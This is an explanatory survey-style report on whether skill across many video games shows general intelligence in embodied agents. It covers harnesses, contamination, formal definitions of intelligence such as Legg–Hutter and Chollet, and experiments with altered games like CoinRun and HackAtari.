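# Generalist embodied agents: what skill across games shows about general intelligence

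## Game-playing agents and what "new" means in a test

An embodied agent is a system that perceives a world and acts in it through a body. The body can be physical, like a robot arm that views a table through a camera and moves the cups on it, or virtual, like a video-game character that the system controls by keyboard and mouse. Researchers have used games to study machine intelligence since the early 1950s, and for most of that time each program played a single game. Since about 2022, several groups have built agents that play many games, and they now test some of these agents in games they were not trained on. Researchers disagree about how far success in these tests is evidence of general intelligence. Much of the disagreement is about what was new in the test and what knowledge and skills the agent already had.

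### Agents, bodies and harnesses

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives the standard description of an agent and its environment as a loop. The environment, which may be a game, a simulation or a room, is in some state. The agent takes an action, the environment enters a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be negative. In chess, the state is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error, shifting it towards actions that brought more reward over the whole game. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

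A chess program receives the position in coded form and returns a legal move, so it has no body in the sense that matters here. Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) describes SIMA, an agent whose body is the game's central character. SIMA receives the images on the screen and an instruction such as "climb the ladder", and it moves the character by keyboard and mouse. It has to recognise the ladder, turn towards it and press the right keys. Some game-playing systems skip that work by calling ready-made commands for navigation or crafting. Luo, Li and colleagues point out in their survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), that such commands build some of the skill needed to play into the interface, so success with them is weaker evidence of perception and control.

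Trial and error is slow when rewards are rare, and many agents learn by copying instead. In behaviour cloning, a network trains on recordings of people at play and learns to predict from each screen image which keys the player pressed. For VPT, a Minecraft agent from 2022, researchers used a small set of such recordings to train one network to infer key presses from video. They then used it to label a much larger body of online footage and trained the player network on that. *NitroGen* (2026) applies behaviour cloning to 40,000 hours of gameplay video from more than 1,000 games. The two methods have different weaknesses. A cloned agent picks up the uneven skill of the people it copies, while an agent that learns from reward can become specialised in the particular reward and world it trained on.

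A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to other uses. Language models such as Gemini are the familiar case, but the data can also be gameplay. *D2E* (2025), for example, pretrains on recordings of desktop games, aiming for skills that transfer to embodied tasks. A language model on its own only turns an input into an output, so to play a game it needs a harness, the software around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation: agentic LLM = LLM + harness. A simple game harness takes a screenshot, adds notes from earlier play, sends both to the model, reads a reply such as "press up", presses the key and starts again. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness also handles recovery from failures and the rule for when to stop.

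Such arrangements can matter as much as the choice of model. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, passed 9% of 100 generated minigames when the games ran in real time and 75% when they paused. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar abstract games, changing the harness raised the same model's score from about 55 points to almost 100. A score reflects the whole configured system, so a comparison between two models means little if their harnesses differ.

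### From Deep Blue to agents that play many games

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It evaluated 200 million positions a second and relied on an opening library supplied by grandmasters. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) observes that programs of this type can't be applied to other problems without a great deal of human work. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) instead used a neural network that learned from raw pixels, with the same architecture and settings for each of seven Atari 2600 games.

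DeepMind's AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, a result experts had thought was at least ten years away. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won test matches against leading players of StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game. Each system was a specialist agent, trained for one game.

Gato, in 2022, was a single network that handled Atari games, robot control and language. In March 2024, Google DeepMind announced that it was shifting its focus from individual games to a general agent, and presented SIMA, which it had trained and tested on nine commercial video games. In December 2026, *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reported an agent trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. The agent works from the pixels on the screen and finishes the main story of large commercial games such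 as Cyberpunk 2077.

### A general algorithm and a general agent

Researchers have called both learning algorithms and trained systems "general", but the word means something different in each case. A general algorithm can learn many games if it is trained from scratch on each one. A generalist agent is a single trained system that plays many games with the same weights, the numbers in a network that training adjusts.

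AlphaZero, the program in Silver and colleagues' paper, is a general algorithm. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search uses both to choose moves while the program plays against itself. Training then shifts the move probabilities towards the moves the search gave most weight, and the estimate towards the actual result. The procedure needs only the rules of the game, and with almost identical settings it reached superhuman play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game. The chess instance has no outputs for placing a stone on a Go board, so it cannot play Go at all.

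*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) took this kind of generality much further. Its algorithm, DreamerV3, learns a world model that predicts the results of possible actions, and trains its policy on those predictions. With one fixed configuration, it beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. But it learns a new world model and a new policy for each task, and Hafner and colleagues leave a single world model across domains to future work. The Atari agents also learned each game separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) states the goal as a single algorithm that can learn each game this way, and training took about a week of computing per game.

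An algorithm that can learn any game is arguably already general in the way that matters, since people have to learn each game too. The strength of this argument depends on how much play the algorithm needs and how much of what it learns helps with other tasks. DreamerV3's agents found diamonds in Minecraft within 100 million steps, or roughly 1,400 hours (58 days) of nonstop play at the game's pace. The agent for the next task starts from scratch, so none of this learning helps it, whereas a person who has learned Minecraft keeps much that is useful elsewhere, such as knowledge of caves, tools and inventory menus.

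A generalist agent that uses the same weights for a hundred training games shows that one network can hold many skills. Luo and colleagues insist that a separate test is needed to show whether any of those skills work in a game outside the training set.

### Degrees of novelty

The mildest change is a new starting state. Minecraft generates a random world for every episode, so DreamerV3 does not see the same terrain twice, but trees, ore and crafting recipes behave as before. The Double Q-learning study started Atari games from points in human experts' games, so an agent that had only memorised one sequence of moves from the opening screen would fail.

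A new task in a known game, such as a side quest left out of training, changes the agent's goal but keeps the controls and most of the rules. Zou reports that Lumine 2 completed the main story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion to Cyberpunk 2077 that was absent from its training. The expansion adds many hours of new material but shares its controls and combat with the base game. Because a new task can have this much in common with the training, *SIMA 2* (2025), on the successor to SIMA, reports results for held-out tasks and held-out environments separately.

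A new game in a familiar genre has its own characters, maps and menus but follows conventions that the agent may have encountered in other games. For example, Lumine 2 was not trained on Phantom Blade Zero, a sword-fighting game, but an agent with experience of other action games can still expect the mouse to turn the camera and an approaching enemy to attack. It may succeed by reusing habits of navigation and object use from those games, with little reasoning about new rules.

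Those expectations are of little use in a game with unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 supplies no instructions, so an agent must act to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. In General Game Playing, a research programme dating from 2005, the program instead receives the rules of an unseen game in a formal language and has to reason from them.

These degrees do not form a strict order of difficulty. Luo and colleagues note that a new mode of the same game can change its objectives and rules substantially, while two different titles may share both. They separate three abilities that can transfer: recognising things when their appearance changes, controlling the character when keys or timing change, and working out consequences when the rules change. A test that changes everything at once shows whether these abilities still work together, but if the agent fails, nobody can tell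 from the score which ability failed.

The help an agent gets in a test matters as much as what the test changes. In a zero-shot test, the agent gets no further training on the new material. Other studies give it demonstrations of the new game or fine-tune it, which means training it further on that game. Multi-Game Decision Transformers, for instance, trained an agent on 41 Atari games and then fine-tuned it on five held-out ones. This measures how well earlier training prepares the agent to learn a new game, but doesn't show how well it would play that game without further training.

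### Contamination

Even if the part of an agent that presses the keys has never been trained on a game, other parts may have encountered it in training. Contamination is the presence of test material, or close descriptions of it, in a model's training data. The risk is considerable for agents built on language models, because their pretraining data may include walkthroughs, source code and public gameplay. For example, a model that has never played the commercial card game Slay the Spire may still have learned from years of advice about which cards to take.

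Luo and colleagues describe SpireBench, a test that renames every term in Slay the Spire to check whether models rely on prior knowledge of the game. The new names are consistent and the rules are unchanged, so a player can still reason from the rules but can't match remembered advice to the terms on the screen. The results showed that part of the models' performance depended on prior knowledge.

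An agent can learn about a test game from images as well as text. In the first SIMA study, the recordings that the agent learned to copy included none of the held-out games, but the researchers had fine-tuned its pretrained vision networks on visual data from some of them. They left Goat Simulator 3 out of that fine-tuning too, which makes its result the uncontaminated one. A "held-out environment" is one that the agent's gameplay training left out, but the agent may still have learned about it in other ways. SIMA 2's held-out environments included Minecraft, which people have documented online in great detail, and the agent's core is a Gemini model that may have seen some of that material in training.

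Prior knowledge of the particular game undermines a test because it lets an agent succeed without the adaptation the test is meant to measure. More general knowledge is acceptable, since people start a new game already knowing what doors, keys and ladders are for, and a test that removed all such knowledge would be unfair to them too.

### From a score to general intelligence

Arguing from games to general intelligence takes three inferences: from a score in one game to skill in that game, from that skill to skill in unseen games, and from skill in unseen games to general intelligence. Different kinds of studies provide evidence about different inferences.

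| Kind of study | Link it tests | How the link could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Altered versions of a mastered game | Score to skill in that game | The agent has memorised positions, colours or sequences of moves |
| Whole playthroughs of well-known games | Score to skill in that game | The harness does much of the work, or the model recalls a walkthrough |
| Training on a growing number of games | Skill in known games to skill in unseen games | Variety helps only with close relatives of the training games |
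| Held-out commercial games | Skill in known games to skill in unseen games | Genre conventions or contamination account for the success |
| Comparisons with people on an unfamiliar game | Skill in known games to skill in unseen games | The agent succeeds only after far more practice than a person needs |
| Purpose-built hidden games | Skill in known games to skill in unseen games | The games are too small or too uniform to stand for games at large |
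| Robots | Skill in unseen games to general intelligence | The skill does not survive outside simulated worlds |

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues have proposed a much harder test of the middle link. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, an agent would have to play and win the top 100 games on Steam, an online game shop, or on Apple's App Store. It could not train on any of the games beforehand, and it would get roughly as much playing time as a person needs.

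Even if a system played new games perfectly, it would take a further argument to conclude that it had general intelligence. *AI GameStore* (2026) bases that argument on the strong claim that the games people could design for one another form a uniquely comprehensive set of tasks for evaluating general intelligence in machines. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of the paper by Togelius and his colleagues, makes the more modest claim that a system that cannot cope with a new video game, which is a controlled and simplified environment, is unlikely to cope with the real world. The modest claim is easier to defend, but although it makes failure in new games count against general intelligence, it does not establish how much success would count in favour.

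## Definitions of general intelligence for an agent that acts

Whether success in unseen games is evidence of general intelligence depends on how we define the term, and researchers define it differently. For example, an agent that masters a hundred games after centuries of simulated practice scores well if we define intelligence by performance, but poorly if we define it by how efficiently the agent learns.

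### Reward across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to put people, dogs, robots and computer programs on a single scale. From expert definitions of human intelligence they distilled one of their own: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula, using the same loop of actions, observations and rewards that reinforcement learning uses. Reward takes the place of instructions, since a tester can't explain a goal to a dog or a simple program but can reward it for getting closer. The formula is:

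Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

An agent π gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. An environment μ gives the probability of each next observation and reward after such a history. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The set is infinite and, with suitable scoring, includes chess, Minecraft and a game of guessing coin tosses.

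K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count for more than complex ones. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's final score.

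Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. With these weights, an agent that prefers simpler explanations earns more reward on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for the definition.

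Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, which take 1, 2 and 3 bits to describe and so have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in Υ. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B or C scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.5 in each scores less, 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375. If the specialist earns its full reward in C instead of A, its score falls to 0.125, while the generalist's stays at 0.4375. An agent can therefore raise Υ either by doing a little better in many environments or by doing much better in one with a large weight.

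Legg and Hutter expect real specialists to resemble the one that has mastered only C. Deep Blue got very high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue could do nothing in simpler environments. They rank it below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations, because that program gets some reward in almost every environment. An agent that also remembers its previous moves ranks higher, and one that plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. They illustrate planning with a playground slide. Climbing it brings no reward at first, but sliding down brings a large one. A shortsighted agent stays at the bottom for the small reward it gets for resting.

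### The choice of reference machine

The specialist's score fell by three quarters when its environment had a weight of 1/8 instead of 1/2. A change of reference machine can have the same effect, because the length of a program depends on the language. Chess takes a shorter program in a language with a built-in command for setting up a chessboard than in one where the programmer has to spell out every rule. If the specialist's environment takes 1 bit to describe on one machine and 3 bits on another, the specialist scores 0.5 on the first and 0.125 on the second, even though its behavior is the same.

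Legg and Hutter pointed out that switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. They expected this constant to be small for reasonable machines. A constant hardly matters for the complexity of very long strings. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

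Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of reference machine can overturn the ranking of agents. For any agent with a fixed first action, there is a computable environment in which that action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. If the reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, the agent scores at most 0.001, however capable it is elsewhere, and agents that begin differently score at least 0.999. The same result holds even for AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score on the original machine. If the two outcomes are swapped, an agent that always does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

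A bad choice of machine causes a pure predictor only a limited number of extra errors, because the predictor sees the right answer after every mistake. An acting agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that starts out assuming that any departure from a fixed routine will very likely bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine brings reasonably good rewards, the agent never departs from it and so never discovers that the assumption is false.

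The proofs show that bad reference machines exist, but not that an ordinary programming language would produce absurd rankings. Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory test for a natural one. An earlier attempt relied on finding a stable probability distribution over machines, based on how easily each can simulate the others, but no such distribution exists. If we instead require the reference machine to be easy to simulate on a second machine, we still have to choose the second machine.

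Anyone who averages an agent's scores over a set of games makes a similar choice. A set of ten racing games and one puzzle game, all weighted equally, favours an agent that drives well. K also can't be computed in general, so a practical test would need a finite sample of environments and a substitute for K. Legg and Hutter suggest substitutes that combine a program's length with its running time. The score would depend on the sample and the substitute as well as on the agent.

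### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Some critics have argued that the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, make a general measure of intelligence impossible in principle. According to these theorems, any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) discusses a version for learning from examples. In this version, every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all problems with yes-or-no answers.

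An agent is playing a game with four red doors and has opened three of them safely. If every arrangement of traps is equally likely, the fourth door hides a trap in half of the arrangements that fit what the agent has seen. The three safe doors therefore don't help it predict what is behind the fourth, and a more intelligent agent couldn't predict it any better.

The theorems depend on the assumption that all arrangements are equally likely. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not assume this, because their measure gives more weight to simple environments. Goldblum and colleagues add evidence that the assumption does not hold for real data. At most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, yet real datasets compress very well. They also reshaped tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained computer vision networks on them. The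 networks learned to predict the right labels, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. A single learner can therefore do well on very different problems if they all tend to have simple patterns. Games have more in common than that, because people design them for other people. In most games, walls block movement and objects stay where the player leaves them.

So the theorems rule out an agent that is better than all others at every conceivable problem, but they allow one that is good at every game people play. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and use the theorems to argue against definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that cover literally any task. They also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost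 none left for each. This second argument is weaker when tasks overlap, since an agent that has learned to navigate in one game has already learned part of what it needs for the next.

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that people are general. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Chollet (2019) notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a page,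 but do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb at finding the longest. Commercial games contain few tasks like finding the longest route, because games that people can't learn don't sell. Success in them is therefore evidence of generality within the human range, but little evidence of anything wider.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its results. They accept that an absurdly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it worked across a wide enough range of environments. François Chollet holds that intelligence lies in the process of acquiring skills, and that a skill is only a product of that process.

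Chollet argues against treating skill as evidence of intelligence because developers can produce skill by building their own knowledge of a task into the system, as the makers of Deep Blue did. They can also supply enormous amounts of training data, as OpenAI did when it trained its Dota 2 agent on 45,000 years of play. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has met together with a good action, and in a new situation looks up the nearest match. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, yet it would have almost no ability to deal with anything unfamiliar.

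Chollet argues that a grandmaster's skill, which most people would take as a sign of intelligence, supports that inference for a person but not for a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with a general ability that would have served for many other things. A machine can reach the same skill by a method that has no other use.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a chosen range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the test differs from the training. In outline, each task contributes:

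skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full definition averages this quantity over the possible courses of training and over all tasks in the range, giving more weight to tasks that people value more. Chollet measures the last three terms relative to the length of the shortest program that plays the game well enough.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program that would still have to be written, given the agent's initial state and the simplest program that does best in training. It is zero if the behaviour that worked in training also works in the test. Priors are the share of the solution that the agent contains before it starts to learn the task. Experience is the relevant new information the agent receives while learning, rather than the hours it plays. If a fast learner takes in everything useful in ten steps, another ninety repetitive steps add nothing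 to its experience, while a learner that needs all hundred steps has all of them counted.

Suppose two agents both reach a skill of 1 in a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.1, so its intelligence score is 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2. The other needs experience of 0.3, so its intelligence score is 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. A table of final game scores would not show this difference.

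Chollet also requires that a test be new to both the system and its developers, because developers who know the test can prepare the system for it. By this standard, success on new levels from a generator the developers already have is weak evidence of general intelligence. He proposes a stricter test in which developers train an agent on one game, and an independent examiner then measures how much experience it needs to reach a set level of skill in several variants the developers have never seen. The variants would have new rules, so that the simplest program that plays the original game perfectly would fail at them.

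These quantities are defined using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Chollet advises comparing only systems with similar priors and listing the priors that a test assumes. For comparisons with people, he recommends assuming the knowledge that infants seem to be born with, namely that objects persist, that some things act towards goals, and the basics of number and geometry. Foundation models fit this scheme badly because a language model starts with far more knowledge than an infant, and Chollet says that such a test should not be used on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Test designers can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by using games in which facts learned elsewhere help little.

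ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. Chollet's original test used small coloured-grid puzzles, and he listed its static format among its weaknesses. ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive games and scores agents on how few actions they need relative to people, and actions are easier to count than information.

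*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. A doctor who has stopped learning still has abilities that most people would call intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than efficient learning. It also warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems already meet them.

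### Breadth and level of performance

Many researchers start from what people can do and ask how much of it a system can match. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which rates a system on performance and generality. Performance is how the system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level, according to their definitions as quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

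The levels of performance run from 0 (no AI) to 5 (superhuman). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, gives the thresholds. A "competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" system the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A superhuman system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo is a narrow virtuoso system because it reaches that level only at Go.

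Under this scheme, it doesn't matter how a system acquired its abilities. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues give priority to what a system can do over the processes behind it, which puts them closer to Legg and Hutter than to Chollet. But they include learning new skills among the tasks a general system must perform. An agent that played a thousand familiar games at the 99th percentile but could not learn another would fall short on that task.

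Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues divide generality into only two categories, "narrow" and "general", and propose five degrees instead. The number of categories matters for an agent like Lumine 2, which was trained on 134 games and has a much wider range than AlphaGo, but still covers only a small part of what people do. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between "narrow" and "general", for complex tasks across several domains. Lumine 2 would fit this category only if its 134 games count as several domains rather than one, which is open to argument.

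*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper bases its measurements on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human cognitive abilities that psychologists derived from decades of test results. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base. Hendrycks and colleagues give AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists give people and combine the results into an AGI Score from 0% to 100%.

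An ordinary average of ability scores can let a strength hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning, and recalculates the score with averages that penalise imbalance to varying degrees. If an agent scores 0.9 for visual processing and 0.1 for memory, the ordinary average is 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.3 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. The lower figures are a better guide to how the agent would manage in a long game, where seeing well is of little use if it forgets which rooms it has searched.

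A game score also doesn't show which of these abilities a failing agent lacked. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the work of Morris and colleagues, adds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or include robust comparisons with people. Games could supply these comparisons, since people and agents can play them under the same conditions. But to show which ability an agent lacks, each game would have to depend on only one, and commercial games seldom do.

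### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Most definitions based on human abilities leave out physical skill. The levels of Morris and colleagues, as reproduced in a table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI*, describe a general system as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues consider only abilities that a digital system can show, but the theory they rely on has 16 broad abilities, listed in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which include touch, the sense of bodily movement and motor skill.

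In essays from around 1990, such as *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent system has to ground its representations in the physical world through sensing and acting. Researchers who gave a program a symbolic description of a room had already done the hard part by deciding what in the room mattered. On this view, a chess program solves only a small part of the problem of intelligence.

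Hans Moravec, also a roboticist, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning only recently. This is now called Moravec's paradox, and Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue that human abilities are specialised for survival in the physical world. They criticise Hassabis for defining AGI by "cognitive" tasks, which seems to exclude walking. They also cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

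Those who think intelligence doesn't require a body can accept everything Moravec observed, since a skill can be difficult without being part of intelligence. People who lose almost all ability to move keep their general intelligence. Legg and Hutter designed their measure to apply to disembodied systems such as chatbots, because any exchange of signals can count as observation and action. Chollet treats reflexes and other low-level control of the body as too specific to matter, unless the aim is to build an artificial human body.

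The disagreement covers two claims. The first is that a system can't develop general intelligence without a body. Language models are evidence against this, since they have learned to reason about many subjects from text, code and images. A defender of Brooks can answer that people with bodies produced that material, so the models learned from the results of physical experience, and that people who can no longer move learned by moving earlier in life. Anyone who gives this answer accepts that a system without a body can acquire much of what people learn by having one.

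The other claim is that physical competence is part of the definition of general intelligence. No experiment can settle this, because it is about which tasks the definition should include. If they include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, a system that can only talk is not fully general, however well it reasons.

An agent with a virtual body falls between the two camps. It works from images and controls its own movements, so it faces part of the problem that Brooks accused others of skipping. But designers decided what matters in the game world, and they left out most of the friction, weight and wear of real objects. Experiments with robots are needed to show whether skill in such worlds carries over to physical ones.

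### What each definition would accept from games

| Definition | Game results that would count | Game results that would count for little |
|---|---|---|
| Reward across all environments (Legg and Hutter) | High reward in a large and varied sample of games, including simple ones | Mastery of one complex game |
| Efficiency at learning new skills (Chollet, ARC Prize) | Reaching a set level in games unknown to both agent and developers, with little prior knowledge and practice | A high score in a known game after unlimited training |
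| Breadth and level of performance (Morris and colleagues) | Matching a stated percentile of skilled adults in many games and learning new ones, as part of a wider range of tasks | Superhuman play in a fixed set of games |
| Human cognitive abilities (*A Definition of AGI*) | Human-level results in games that isolate abilities such as memory or visual processing | A total score that mixes many abilities |
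| Superhuman adaptability (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Fast learning of new games, continuing past the human level | Matching people across games without learning anything new |
| Intelligence grounded in a body (Brooks) | Play from raw images with low-level controls, as partial evidence that physical tests would have to confirm | Play from coded positions or with ready-made commands |

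## What a game champion can do when the game is changed

An agent that plays one game at a superhuman level may know the game, in the sense that it tracks the ball, avoids the enemies and pursues the goal. Or it may have learned responses that work only while the game looks and behaves exactly as it did in training. Both kinds of agent score well in the original game, so researchers tell them apart by changing the game after training and letting the agent play the new version with no further practice.

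### Why a change can reveal a shortcut

Suppose that in every maze an agent trains on, the exit is next to a red lamp. The agent can learn to look for the exit or to look for the lamp. Both rules earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours the right one. If a researcher then moves the lamp to another corner, an agent that looks for the exit still gets out, but one that looks for the lamp goes to the lamp instead. The second agent has learned a shortcut, a rule that relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer throughout training. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

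A lower score in the altered game does not prove that the agent used a shortcut, because the new version may be harder even for a player who understands the game perfectly. The most informative changes therefore keep the difficulty the same or reduce it.

Early experiments did not always meet this condition. *Schema Networks* (2017), by Ken Kansky and colleagues, took an agent trained on standard Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and tested it on variations with the same physics. One variation had a wall in the middle and another had random targets. The agent used A3C, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from reward. Kansky's system instead learned which collisions cause which effects and planned with that model. It outscored A3C in every variation, even though the A3C figures averaged only the best two of five training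 runs. But Kansky and colleagues were not surprised that A3C failed, because the policy that works in standard Breakout no longer applied. An agent that understood the standard game well might also have failed.

### The moved coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so memorising one route doesn't help, but in the standard game the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, trained agents on this version and then put the coin in random places. The agents still got through the levels, but they often missed the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in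 the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The success rate alone can hide the problem by suggesting partial understanding. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. An agent that just heads right will often run into the coin on the way, and the trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by counting how often an agent that ignored the coin would have touched it. Their agents missed the real coin less often than such an agent would have, so the coin did have some influence on them.

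Breaking the link between the coin and the end of the level during training was enough to fix the problem. In DeepMind's replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level went on to find coins anywhere. The agent in the other study hadn't learned to do this despite training on 100,000 levels, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level.

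### Simplified Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) expanded such tests with their HackAtari software, which offers more than 200 altered versions of over 30 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so the software changes numbers in the game's memory during play. Most of the changes make a game easier or affect only how it looks. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and in one altered version all the cars stand still.

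The study tested six reinforcement learning algorithms on 17 games and 32 altered versions. Each agent had trained only on the original version of one game, for 200 million frames. For comparison, the study recruited people online and assigned each person one of 15 games. The participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. The final data cover 128 people.

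The table gives typical scores before and after the change for people and for two of the algorithms, PPO and IMPALA.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing | The player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
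| Breakout | The paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Pong | The opponent freezes after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Frostbite | The ice floes line up and stay still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Space Invaders | The shields are three pixels further right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Bank Heist | Police cars replace two banks | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
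| Ms. Pac-Man | A different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the six algorithms, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them, and the others lost more.

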